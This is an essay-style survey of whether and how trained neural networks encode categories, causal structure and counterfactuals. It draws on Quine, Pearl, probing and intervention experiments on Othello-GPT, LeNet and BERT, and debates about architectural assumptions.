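# Ontological commitments of trained neural networks: the categories, causes and counterfactuals they encode

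## Layers, features and ontological commitment: the terms needed

A neural network is a computer program made of simple arithmetic steps, whose numerical settings come from data rather than from a programmer. Engineers run many examples through it, an automatic procedure adjusts the settings until the outputs improve, and the finished program can recognise a face, translate a sentence or play a board game. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people decide how such a model learns but not what it learns. Between input and output, the program transforms its data several times, and each transformation keeps some differences between inputs and drops others. Ontology is the part of philosophy that asks what there is. To ask about the ontological commitments of a trained network is to ask what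 the world would have to contain, and how its parts would have to be related, for those transformations to be correct.

### One image, two layers

Take an image of four pixels, two by two, and a classifier that has to label the bright bar in it as upright or flat. With 1 for bright and 0 for dark, in reading order, an image with a bright left column becomes the list x = (1, 0, 1, 0). That list is all the network gets. Its first layer turns x into another list, h, by the rule

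h = f(Wx + b)

Here W is a grid of numbers (the weights), b is a list of numbers (the biases), and f is a fixed function, which in this case replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each row of W, together with its bias, makes one neuron. Suppose there are four. The first has weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and bias −1, so its sum is the left column minus the right column minus 1, which comes to 1. The other three detect a bright right column, top row and bottom row in the same way. Their sums are −3, −1 and −1, which f turns into zeros, so h = (1, 0, 0, 0).

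The next layer applies the same kind of rule to h. Of its two neurons, "upright" adds the left and right entries and "flat" adds the top and bottom ones. The output is (1, 0), and the label is "upright".

An image with a bright right column, x = (0, 1, 0, 1), differs from the first image in every pixel. The first layer gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which differs from the earlier list in two places. The second layer gives (1, 0) again, so the two images can't be told apart from the output.

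The numbers in h are activations, which the network computes anew for each image using the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed once training has ended. The weights in this example were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy rather than learned through training.

Real networks chain many more layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the chain as a⁽⁰⁾ = x and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), so each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's. Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that early layers of an image network detected edges and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns, as Barez and colleagues recount. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, instead of replacing the list. Each layer still has weights, biases and a nonlinear function.

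### Features, chosen and learned

In much of statistics, a feature is an input that a person picked. A bank that predicts loan repayments might use income, age and past defaults, so we know which categories its model starts from. The bar classifier starts from pixels, and neither "left column" nor "upright" is among its inputs. In a real network, training would have produced these two features.

A concept bottleneck model falls between these cases. It forces the computation through a layer whose entries stand for concepts that people named in advance. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy falls when the list leaves out something relevant, and that the model cannot discover a feature its designers did not list. An unconstrained network can discover such features, but people then have to examine the network to identify them, and some may have no natural description in human terms.

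What they go looking for varies. Joshi and colleagues find four different things going by the name of feature:

- A single neuron, like the left-column neuron above. In large networks many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which is why researchers have largely moved on from this unit.
- A direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. "Upright" is a direction in the first layer of the bar classifier: no neuron there stands for it, but the sum of the left and right entries does. In symbols it is v · h with v = (1, 1, 0, 0).
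- A dictionary element, which is one of the vectors that a sparse autoencoder uses when it rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.
- A node in a circuit, a circuit being a part of the network that researchers single out as producing some behaviour.

Whether researchers examine neurons or dictionary elements greatly affects what they find. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues took a random sample from a dictionary of about a million elements for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and compared each element with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sample, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A neuron-by-neuron inventory of that model would therefore miss most of what the dictionary picks out.

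Researchers also disagree about what calling something a "feature" implies. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal bearing on it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a broader definition and counts any single number computed from the input as a unit that might have a meaning. Joshi and colleagues define features by geometry alone and leave their meaning to be established afterwards.

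A more serious ambiguity is in the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes means a piece of the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The simplest remedy is to use "feature" for the part or direction of a layer's activations that does the varying, and "property" for what it varies with. The distinction matters because a researcher can be right that a direction drives a network's output but wrong about which property it represents.

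### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a layer's activations. The best-known example uses Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a transformer that receives only a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. It has 25 million weights and biases, nobody gave it the rules, and more than 99% of its predictions are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right 52.95% of the time. Their best probes, small two-layer networks, were right about 98% of the time in the middle layers, according to *A Model of Understanding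 in Deep Learning Systems* (2026).

Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums, at first seemed unable to recover the board well. Then Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and linear probes reached high accuracy by layer 4. The information had been there all along, but the earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories.

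Even an accurate probe supports only a limited conclusion. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the layer already holds, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from how much decoding it takes to extract it. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the information. A probe on the first layer of the bar classifier could tell a left bar from a right bar every time, even though the output does not depend on that difference.

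To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene by setting some activations to chosen values, letting the rest of the computation run, and watching the output. In the bar classifier, changing h from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0) turns left into right without altering the computation downstream. Changing it to (0, 0, 1, 0) flips the label to "flat" while the image stays the same. The same method works for Othello, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a careful version. The experimenters pick an altered board that is legal and allows different moves from the real one. They change the activations to match the altered board, leave the list of moves as it was, and compare the network's predictions with the moves the altered board allows. Li and colleagues had already found that the predictions follow the edited board.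 This is good evidence that the network computes its moves from those activations, though other activations may also carry the board.

### Three kinds of causal question

The difference between reading and intervening is an instance of a more general distinction between kinds of questions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) ranks these kinds on a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual.

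Association concerns which things occur together. For example, we can use a survey to check whether people with headaches who took aspirin feel better an hour later more often than people who took nothing, by comparing P(better | aspirin) with P(better | no aspirin). This comparison cannot show whether aspirin works. If only people with the worst headaches take aspirin, they may do worse as a group even though it helps every one of them.

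Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts. Pearl writes P(better | do(aspirin)), where "do" means the person takes the pill whatever they would otherwise have chosen. A randomised trial estimates this probability. It might find that 60 of 100 people recover with aspirin and 40 of 100 without.

A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. For example, Ana took aspirin in the trial and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. The trial results can't settle this. If 40% of people recover either way and another 20% recover only with aspirin, the chance that Ana needed it is 20 in 60, or one third. If instead 60% recover only with aspirin and the other 40% recover only without it, because it makes them worse, then Ana certainly needed it. The second possibility is medically far-fetched, but in both, 60% of people recover with aspirin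 and 40% without it, so the trial results would be the same. Since we can't observe what would have happened to Ana without aspirin, an answer needs further assumptions about how recovery comes about. Pearl writes these as a structural causal model, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors.

Answers on a higher rung of the ladder determine those on lower rungs, but lower-rung answers don't determine higher ones, however much data there is. Joshi and colleagues apply this to research on networks, where a probe shows an association and an edit to activations shows the effect of an intervention. They complain that researchers often describe evidence from a low rung as if it came from a higher one, for example by restating "refusal is decodable from this layer" as "this layer computes refusal".

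The ladder can be applied to causal questions about the network's own parts, as in the Othello experiments, or about the world its training data came from. These two uses are easy to confuse. Editing the activations of a medical network, for example, is an experiment on the network, not on patients.

### What a theory is committed to

The remaining term, ontological commitment, comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* describes a theory's ontological commitments, in the idea's basic form, as the things that must exist for the theory to be true. A theory that includes "there are elephants" is committed to elephants, though not to any particular elephant.

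In most cases it is less obvious what a theory is committed to, so philosophers wanted a test. In *On What There Is* (1948), W. V. Quine proposed what became the standard one, which ignores a theory's names and nouns and looks at its use of "something". The theory is first rewritten so that every claim about existence takes the form "there is something such that…". It is then committed to whatever must be among those somethings for its claims to be true. Quine's slogan was "To be is, purely and simply, to be the value of a variable", where a variable is the logician's counterpart of "something" or "it".

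In his examples, "Some dogs are white" requires that some things be white dogs, but not that there be a further thing called whiteness or doghood. "Some species are cross-fertile" does require species, because "some" now ranges over species. Anyone who holds that there is a prime number between 1000 and 1010 (there is one, 1009) is committed to numbers. A person can avoid such a commitment by finding a rewording that serves the same purpose without requiring the unwanted things. Someone who could restate the claim about species as a claim about individual animals, for example, would not be committed to species.

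As Quine stressed, the test identifies what must exist for a theory to be true, but not whether the theory is true. Nor does it list the concepts the theory can express, which philosophers, following Quine, call its "ideology". For example, "white" belongs to the ideology of the sentence about dogs, even though whiteness is not in its ontology. Because a theory in Quine's sense is a set of sentences and a trained network is a set of weights, it is an open question whether the test applies to networks at all.

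Computer scientists use "ontology" and "ontological commitment" in a different sense. Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, defined an ontology as an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". In practice, this is an agreed vocabulary with definitions, which lets separate programs exchange information. Ontological commitments are then agreements to use that vocabulary consistently. The builders and users of a planning program might agree, for example, that time comes in points and durations and that events produce resources. These commitments are written down, and they govern only what passes between programs. Gruber explicitly says they place no demands on the form or content of the knowledge inside each program. The case of a trained network is nearly the opposite, because the question is what the network encodes internally, and no one agreed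 on a vocabulary for it.

Suppose a hospital trains a network on its records to predict whose headache will clear. The first question is which categories the network uses. It might have a feature for migraine, or for a group of patients that no doctor has named. The second is what causal structure it encodes. It might encode that aspirin relieves headaches, or only that taking aspirin and recovering tend to occur together. The third is which counterfactuals it encodes. If Ana's record shows that she took aspirin and recovered, do the network's layers contain any information about how she would have done without it?

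## Whether a network can be committed to anything, and where its assumptions come from

A sceptic would say that Quine's test does not apply to networks. If so, the hospital's network could have a feature for migraine and predict every recovery correctly without being committed to the existence of migraines, patients or anything else in the hospital.

### The sceptical argument

The argument has three premises.

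1. Only sentences with a definite meaning have ontological commitments, and they have them through phrases like "there is something such that…", which logicians call quantifiers.
2. A trained network contains no sentences, and so no quantifiers.
3. People can describe a network in sentences, namely its equations, but those sentences need only numbers in order to be true.

It follows that anyone who accepts the equations is committed to numbers and to nothing more.

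The first premise is Quine's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that sentences without an interpretation mean nothing and have no commitments. People derive their commitments from the theories they accept. But things other than sentences can also be right or wrong. A street map has no quantifiers, yet it is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is none, and it seems natural to say that the map requires the bridge to exist. If a network's internal states can be right or wrong in a similar way (under conditions that need a separate account), then the first premise is too narrow.

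Printing "there are elephants" doesn't make a language model a counterexample to the second premise, because that sentence is an output. The same weights will print "there was a unicorn" in a fairy tale and "there are no unicorns" in an answer about zoology, so we can't pool a model's outputs and call the result its theory.

The third premise is hard to fault. The bar classifier's equations turn four input numbers into two output numbers, and nothing in them specifies that the inputs are pixels. If the same four inputs came from thermometers in the corners of a greenhouse, with 1 for hot and 0 for cold, the "left column" neuron would detect that the west side is hot and the east side cold, without any change to the weights. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) makes the general point that a network's weights represent whatever its training data represent, and that data represent something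 only because people have interpreted them.

So the bare equations have no commitments to things in the world, but something else connected with the network might. The candidates are the theory its builders hold, the best interpretation of its internal workings, and the conditions under which it will keep succeeding. Three simple systems help to test these candidates. The first is a lookup table that gives the same outputs as the bar classifier for the sixteen possible black-and-white images of four pixels. The second is a linear regression that predicts a US presidential candidate's share of the vote from a favourability rating in Gallup polls, using the rule share = w × rating + b. The third is LeNet, a classic network that classifies images of handwritten digits.

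### The modeller's theory

The regression suits the first candidate best. Researchers chose favourability as the input because they thought that a good impression of a politician could help explain votes. That theory assumes that voters form impressions and act on them. It also lets us read w, otherwise just the slope of a line, as the extra vote that goes with an extra point of favourability. The lookup table's commitment to dividing bars into upright and flat comes from the person who compiled it.

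The approach only partly works for LeNet. Whoever labelled the images supplied the ten classes, and the engineers chose a design suited to local patterns of pixels, but no modeller had a theory of the learned features in between. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, contrasts a network's "theory", which forms during training and which nobody writes down, with Newton's mechanics, which critics could read and dispute line by line.

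It's also unclear what modellers do believe about learned features. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classifies five papers by whether they treat the structure inside networks as discovered or as imposed by design and training. Three treated it as a useful construction, and none treated it as existing independently in nature. These proportions mean very little, because one person did all the coding and chose the papers partly for being technically accessible. I think it matters more that Culcu had to infer the positions, since such papers often leave them implicit. If modellers haven't formed a theory of learned features, that theory can't be the source of a network's commitments.

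### The best interpretation

Perhaps, then, we should interpret the network before asking what it is committed to, as we would with a text in a foreign language. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer an exact way to do this, treating each neuron as a reason in the everyday sense that black clouds are a reason to expect rain. A reason can favour several claims to different degrees, which suits neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

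The interpreter starts by choosing a finite set of situations that the network might face, called possible worlds. A proposition is a set of worlds, the ones where it is true. A neuron's "reasons vector" lists its activation in each world. To find how strongly the neuron favours a proposition A, the interpreter gives every world a starting probability, multiplies each probability by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Then

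strength = ½ log (new odds of A ÷ old odds of A)

A positive strength counts for A and a negative one against it.

In the bar classifier, take four worlds, with the bar on the left, right, top or bottom, and give each a probability of ¼. The left-column neuron has activations 1, 0, 0 and 0, which multiplies the weight of the first world by e, about 2.72. The odds of "left" rise from 1/3 to 2.72/3, for a strength of 0.5. The odds of "upright" rise from 1 to (2.72 + 1)/2, or 1.86, for a strength of about 0.31. "Flat" has a strength of about −0.31. So the neuron supports "left" most and "upright" somewhat, and it counts against "flat".

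For LeNet, Hornischer and Leitgeb used 1,024 image-label pairs as worlds. Neurons in early layers were weak reasons for or against any digit, and neurons in later layers were stronger ones. To test these readings, they took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against it, and pushed their activations hard in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then always failed to give the right answer. Making it output a chosen digit that wasn't in the image was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. In a small language model that judged film reviews, changing ten activations in the last layer reversed 97.9% of its correct "positive" verdicts, and a similar change reversed 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones. These changes were several times the size of the original activations, so I think the results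 are better evidence that the neurons affect the output than that each one means what its strengths suggest.

The method bears on the sceptic's argument because it needs no sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one test under which a theory is committed to a kind of thing if every possible world where the theory is true contains at least one thing of that kind. Since propositions are already sets of worlds here, we could apply that test to whatever proposition a neuron favours, and the neuron would have commitments without using quantifiers.

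A known fault of this test is that if numbers exist in every possible world, it counts every theory as committed to numbers, even a theory about dogs. The problem would be worse for LeNet because its digits were all written by hand. Every world in the set therefore contains a hand, so the test would count every neuron as committed to hands.

The interpretation also depends on which worlds the interpreter chooses, because they determine which claims the network's activations can be reasons for. Hornischer and Leitgeb call this the main conceptual choice in the method, and mention that a world could include who wrote the digit, or which digit the writer meant. If the worlds record only images and labels, no interpreter will find that a neuron favours "a left-handed person wrote this", because the worlds don't specify who wrote the digit.

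How much the network contributes to an interpretation varies a good deal. The lookup table has no intermediate states, so an interpretation of it can only repeat its sixteen rows. In the regression, a high predicted share is a reason to expect a win, whether good impressions cause votes or a strong economy causes both. LeNet's hidden layers give an interpreter much more to examine.

An interpretation may also describe a network accurately even if the network misrepresents the world. Hornischer and Leitgeb call an interpretation faithful if it matches the network's workings and correct if its structure matches that of reality. To check correctness, they showed that images of the same digit cluster together in a late layer of LeNet, though not in the first. But a classifier with over 99% accuracy almost has to group images by digit just before its output, so we learn little from this check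 about categories that nobody labelled.

### What continued success requires

Under the remaining candidate definition, a network's commitments are whatever must be true of the world for its predictions to remain correct, regardless of what anyone meant.

A network must have some assumptions of this sort, because no amount of data guarantees anything about new cases. Andrews traces the point to David Hume, who argued that past sunrises can't by themselves make tomorrow's certain, and to the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory. Roughly, these show that if we average over all possible environments and count each equally, no learning method does better on new cases than any other. Suppose each of the sixteen possible black-and-white images with four pixels is either "upright" or "flat", and we know fifteen of the labels. Two complete labellings fit what we know, one in which the last image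 is "upright" and one in which it is "flat". If we count them equally, either guess is right half the time. A network that does well on new images must therefore be relying on some regularity in the world.

Each system's success depends on different conditions. The lookup table already lists every black-and-white image, so it depends only on people continuing to use the labels in the same way. The regression depends on the line relating favourability to votes staying the same, for whatever reason. LeNet depends on people continuing to write digits much as they did in the training data, and on images being free of certain small disturbances. When Hornischer and Leitgeb added noise designed to mislead an ordinarily trained LeNet, its accuracy fell from over 99% to 69.9%, and to 27.1% with stronger noise. LeNet's success therefore depends on the absence of such noise, even though a list of its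 categories would not include that condition.

That suggests the approach counts too much. LeNet's success also depends on a supply of electricity, which we wouldn't call part of its ontology. The approach also leaves things out. The bar classifier and its lookup table agree on all sixteen images, so their success on those images depends on exactly the same things in the world, even though only one of them has a left-column feature. Their outputs differ only on inputs outside the table. Given a grey image, x = (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), the network outputs 0.6 for "upright" and 0 for "flat", while the table has no row for it. The network in effect assumes that a slightly faint bar is still a bar, which we couldn't have learned from its record on the original sixteen images.

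The sceptic seems right that the equations alone don't commit anyone to the existence of things in the world, but a network still seems to involve such commitments. They come partly from the people who built it and partly from how its activations behave under an interpretation, and the conditions of its success limit what they can be. Only interpretation can identify the commitments in the learned features. To find the assumptions behind the data and the design, we have to look at what the modellers did.

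### What counts as a family

Those assumptions matter in practice to social scientists, who disagree about what families and other groups are. Many would like predictions that don't depend on settling that disagreement, and an argument in the philosophy of social science concerns whether neural networks can provide such predictions.

Suppose a researcher wants to predict children's school results from the structure of their families. A regression needs that structure expressed as one or more numbers. The researcher might use the number of parents at home, but then has to decide who counts as a parent, whether a child can have more than two, and how to count parents who have separated and found new partners. The inputs could include "divorced parents" and "hours spent with grandparents", and using only the first builds the nuclear family into the model. The researcher will also read the weight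 on that input as the effect of family structure, so a mistaken idea of what families are will distort the findings.

A neural network doesn't need the coding. It could take family members' text messages to each other, or their answers to open-ended survey questions, and form whatever internal features help it predict the results. If grandparents matter, the network may develop a feature that reflects this even if no one has decided that they belong to the family. On this argument, networks can avoid some ontological assumptions that a regression can't.

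Polhill and Salt (2017), in *The Importance of Ontological Structure*, hold that neural networks have almost no ontology apart from the labels on their inputs and outputs. In their view, the architecture, or how the layers connect, mainly determines how flexible a curve the network can fit. The chapter's main purpose is to defend agent-based models, which are simulations whose programmers specify the kinds of individuals involved and how they behave. Polhill and Salt argue that a good fit to data is weak grounds for trusting a model, and that an arbitrary model often needs more data than anyone can obtain. The richer structure of an agent-based model, they argue, narrows the choice of possible models. They think a network's thin ontology leaves fewer reasons to favor it beyond its fit.

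The argument from social science is that even the claim of a thin ontology is misleading, because assumptions come back in two places. The first is the input. The Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest, gave entrants survey data from interviews with a child and the child's mother, father and "primary caregiver". A network trained on these data can form its own features, but only from answers to questions that somebody wrote with a picture of the family in mind. Raw text messages are better, but someone still has to collect them. A research assistant who gathers messages from parents and grandparents but not from the parents' friends has decided, before training begins, who belongs to the family.

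The architecture is the other source of a network's assumptions. Some choices seem harmless, such as which nonlinear function to use, but others restrict which parts of the input can affect which. A convolutional network detects local patterns, which suits images. A one-directional LSTM, an older design for text, processes its input in order and updates a running state at each step, so its encoding of a word can't depend on later words. Suppose a researcher uses one to model how a company makes decisions, and feeds in the views of the chief manager, then the department managers, then the marketing department. The encoding of each view can't depend on views lower in the hierarchy. If the chief defers to the department managers, so that the chief's decision is simply whatever they decide, the encoding of the chief's view can't reflect that.

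The restriction in this example applies only to the LSTM's intermediate states. By the last step the LSTM has read every view, so its final state can depend on all of them together, and a prediction made from that state could still respond to a pattern of deference. The restriction becomes an assumption about the company only if someone interprets the state at the chief's position as the chief's view and the order of reading as the order of influence. An architecture limits what a network can compute, but only a modeller or interpreter can turn that limit into a claim about what depends on what.

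Shakeri makes a much stronger claim, that the architecture lays down the structure of a world and training merely finds the settings within it. This is hard to reconcile with the transformer, which engineers have used for text, images and proteins. Transformers can learn from data which parts of the input matter to which, which is an advantage according to the argument from social science. But many language models are transformers in which each word can draw only on earlier ones, so transformers don't remove the issue entirely. The strength of a learned connection also doesn't show whether one thing partly makes up another or the two merely tend to occur together. In *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) addresses the further question of whether a network's structure can support conclusions about its subject at all.

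Mistaken assumptions can do harm in three ways. First, the network may predict badly, for instance because its design suits local patterns and the data contain long-range ones. Second, it may predict well but be of limited use for the researcher's question. A network trained only on messages between parents and children can show how well parents' messages predict school results, which is less than the researcher wanted to know about families. Third, the assumptions limit what anyone can conclude from the trained model. The LSTM's design only allows influence to run down the hierarchy, so finding that pattern in its encodings is not evidence about the company. The researcher would have to compare it with a network that allows influence in both directions.

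### How much theory machine learning needs

Andrews argues more broadly against the idea of assumption-free learning, the belief among many scientists and some philosophers that machine learning lets data "speak for themselves" without any theory of the subject. Andrews uses "theory" to mean any prior conception of what is under study, including ordinary expertise, and argues that it enters when researchers formulate the problem, collect and prepare the data, design and train the model, and judge the results.

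Two cases support the claim. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, and its builders used biological knowledge throughout. They gave it the sequences of related proteins, because positions that vary together across species are often in contact in the folded protein. They also penalised predictions that broke known rules about the geometry of chemical bonds. The second case is a popular method for studying which genes are active in individual cells. It compresses measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional picture, in which researchers look for groups of cells. Its users recommend it because it is driven by the data. When the biologists Chari and Pachter tried it on a known shape, the picture hid the shape and showed groups that didn't exist.

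The comparison is uncontrolled. AlphaFold's builders could check its predictions against known protein structures, but researchers looking for unknown groups of cells usually have nothing to check against, which could account for much of the difference. The second method also isn't a neural network. Still, it shows that people can mistake the effects of their tools for facts about cells, and are more likely to do so if they believe the tools assume nothing.

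On both Andrews's view and the argument from social science, networks aren't neutral, but the two views differ on whether networks assume less than other methods. Andrews denies that inductive methods lie on a scale from more theoretical to less, since all of them need both theory and data. That seems too strong to me. Even without such a scale, a model that makes all of another's assumptions plus others assumes more. The family example doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the network drops the coding of family structure but adds the assumption that text messages carry the relevant information. Neither set of assumptions contains the other. I think the network is useful because it lets researchers put off a particular decision about families, but the case that it assumes less overall is weaker.

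### Networks without an ontology

All of this assumes that a network contains categories, even if an interpreter has to name them. Researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, often hope to find a network's ontology and translate human concepts into it. *Deconfusing Ontology in AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether we should expect a network to have an ontology at all.

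It defines an ontology as the objects, relations and functions of a mind's internal formal language. This implies two stages, one that puts the input into that language and one that reasons with the result:

F(x) = R(O(x))

F is the whole system, O is the ontology and R is the reasoner. Almost anything can serve as O, but R must correspond to some process of symbolic reasoning, such as a calculation over a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. A loose definition requires only that F can be written as O followed by R, while a strict one requires the actual computation to be divided this way. If F consists of basic steps f₁ to fₙ, the strict definition requires the first k to make up O and the rest to make up R.

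A network doesn't fit this picture if it has no point where sorting ends and reasoning begins. That may be true of an image network, because its later layers do much the same kind of arithmetic as the early ones. The post calls what remains "floating abstractions", spread along the whole computation. A network could also have too many such points, as the bar classifier does on black-and-white images. If we cut it after the first layer, the ontology consists of bright columns and rows, and the rest of the network applies the rule "upright if left or right". If we cut it before the first layer, the ontology consists of the pixels, and the whole network applies a longer rule about which pixels are bright. Both rules are plain logic, and the definition gives no grounds for choosing between them.

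John Wentworth's "gooder regulator theorem" shows that if a system keeps as little information as possible about what it has observed and still performs optimally on a very wide range of later tasks, it must contain the equivalent of the best probabilistic estimate of the state of the world. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network contains such a model because, as Wentworth points out, ordinary training doesn't cover such a range of tasks, so the network can discard information that the theorem's system would have to keep.

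In the comments, one reader liked the two-stage picture as a simplification but offered others, in which an ontology is the set of variables in a program that predicts the data, or the hidden variables that a statistical learner infers from the data. These definitions focus on how a system divides up its model of the world. The same reader added that alignment researchers are often discussing future systems, which many of them expect to be more like agents with a world model. That may be true, but it doesn't help us understand the networks we have. Another reader thought the idea was simpler than the post made it. In this reader's view, a system has an ontology if it can tell one thing from another, as a sensor does when it changes its voltage once the light passes a threshold.

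If the light sensor counts as having commitments, so does the lookup table. In Quine's terms, telling bright from dark gives the sensor a little ideology, meaning a distinction it can draw, but leaves open whether it requires anything to exist. The suggestion about hidden variables is more promising, because researchers can test a version of it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes that a network's internal state contains a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, turns that state into a simplified copy of the process behind the data, with its structure intact. This definition requires neither a reasoner nor a dividing line. Othello-GPT appears to qualify, since linear probes can recover the board from its activations, although the definition doesn't require the network to use the board.

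## When an internal state attributes a property to an input

A network attributes a property to an input when it treats the input as having that property, which it can do even when the input lacks it. If a probe can recover the state of an Othello board whether or not the network uses that information, then a successful probe doesn't show that the network attributes anything to the board.

Suppose a faulty camera sends the bar classifier an image with one very bright pixel, x = (2, 0, 0, 0). The image has no bright column or row. The left-column neuron's sum is still 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for a real left bar, and the next layer adds it to "upright" as usual. The top-row neuron's sum is also 1. An imputed property is one that a network's processing treats the input as having, whether or not the input has it. Here the network seems to impute a bright left column and a bright top row.

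The neuron is the vehicle, and "the left column is bright" is its content, if that is the right reading. Early research on circuits often failed to distinguish the two, as the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows with quotations. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which puts features inside the network. Elsewhere they mentioned neurons for "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used "feature" for things that neurons respond to, such as the colour red, but sometimes for directions in the network's activations.

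### Three conditions for representing a property

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns each of three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into an experiment. A layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the rest of the network uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle be wrong about it. Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

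To test for information, an experimenter trains a probe and tries it on new inputs. The probe's average loss, which is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, sets a minimum for the information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

H(Z) is the uncertainty about property Z before observing the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Z has two equally common values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about Z. The bar classifier's output layer fails this test for "left or right" because its activations are the same for both bars.

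To test whether a network uses information about a property, an experimenter can change its activations so that probes become less certain about that property while probes for other properties give the same answers as before. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, suppose a language model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the experimenter has disturbed something else.

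The first layer of the bar classifier fails the test for use, because replacing h = (1, 0, 0, 0) with (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) removes the difference between left and right but does not change the output, which is still (1, 0).

Harding tests for representational error by asking whether correcting the activations would improve the output. In an invented example, the language model BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keeps other properties fixed, and checks whether BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability. If it doesn't, those activations did not cause the mistake.

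A state can be wrong only if it stands for something beyond itself. The first number in the bar classifier's input is always an accurate record of itself, but if it stands for the brightness of a spot in the scene, a dead pixel can make it wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that Fred Dretske's notion of information also rules out misrepresentation, because a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Harding's statistical notion allows misrepresentation, because a probe can be reliable overall and still be mistaken about a particular input.

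Some papers don't require that an internal state be capable of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls this condition redundant for identifying beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. For imputed properties, though, the condition seems essential, because without the possibility of error, treating an input as having a property is no different from merely varying with that property.

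*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's conditions are relative to a task. The same activations might represent grammatical number when a model chooses verbs but not when it judges film reviews, so claims about representation become less general. This is a real drawback for anyone who wants one list of a network's commitments, but a single list would not show that networks can use information for one task and not for another.

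### Information that goes unused

The condition about use matters because networks may not use everything a probe can find. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with its accuracy after they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

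| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical link to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

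Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT's internal states fairly well, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was erased. It clearly did use parts of speech. The evidence that it used grammatical links is weaker than it seems, because erasing them removed 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions hurt its predictions almost as much.

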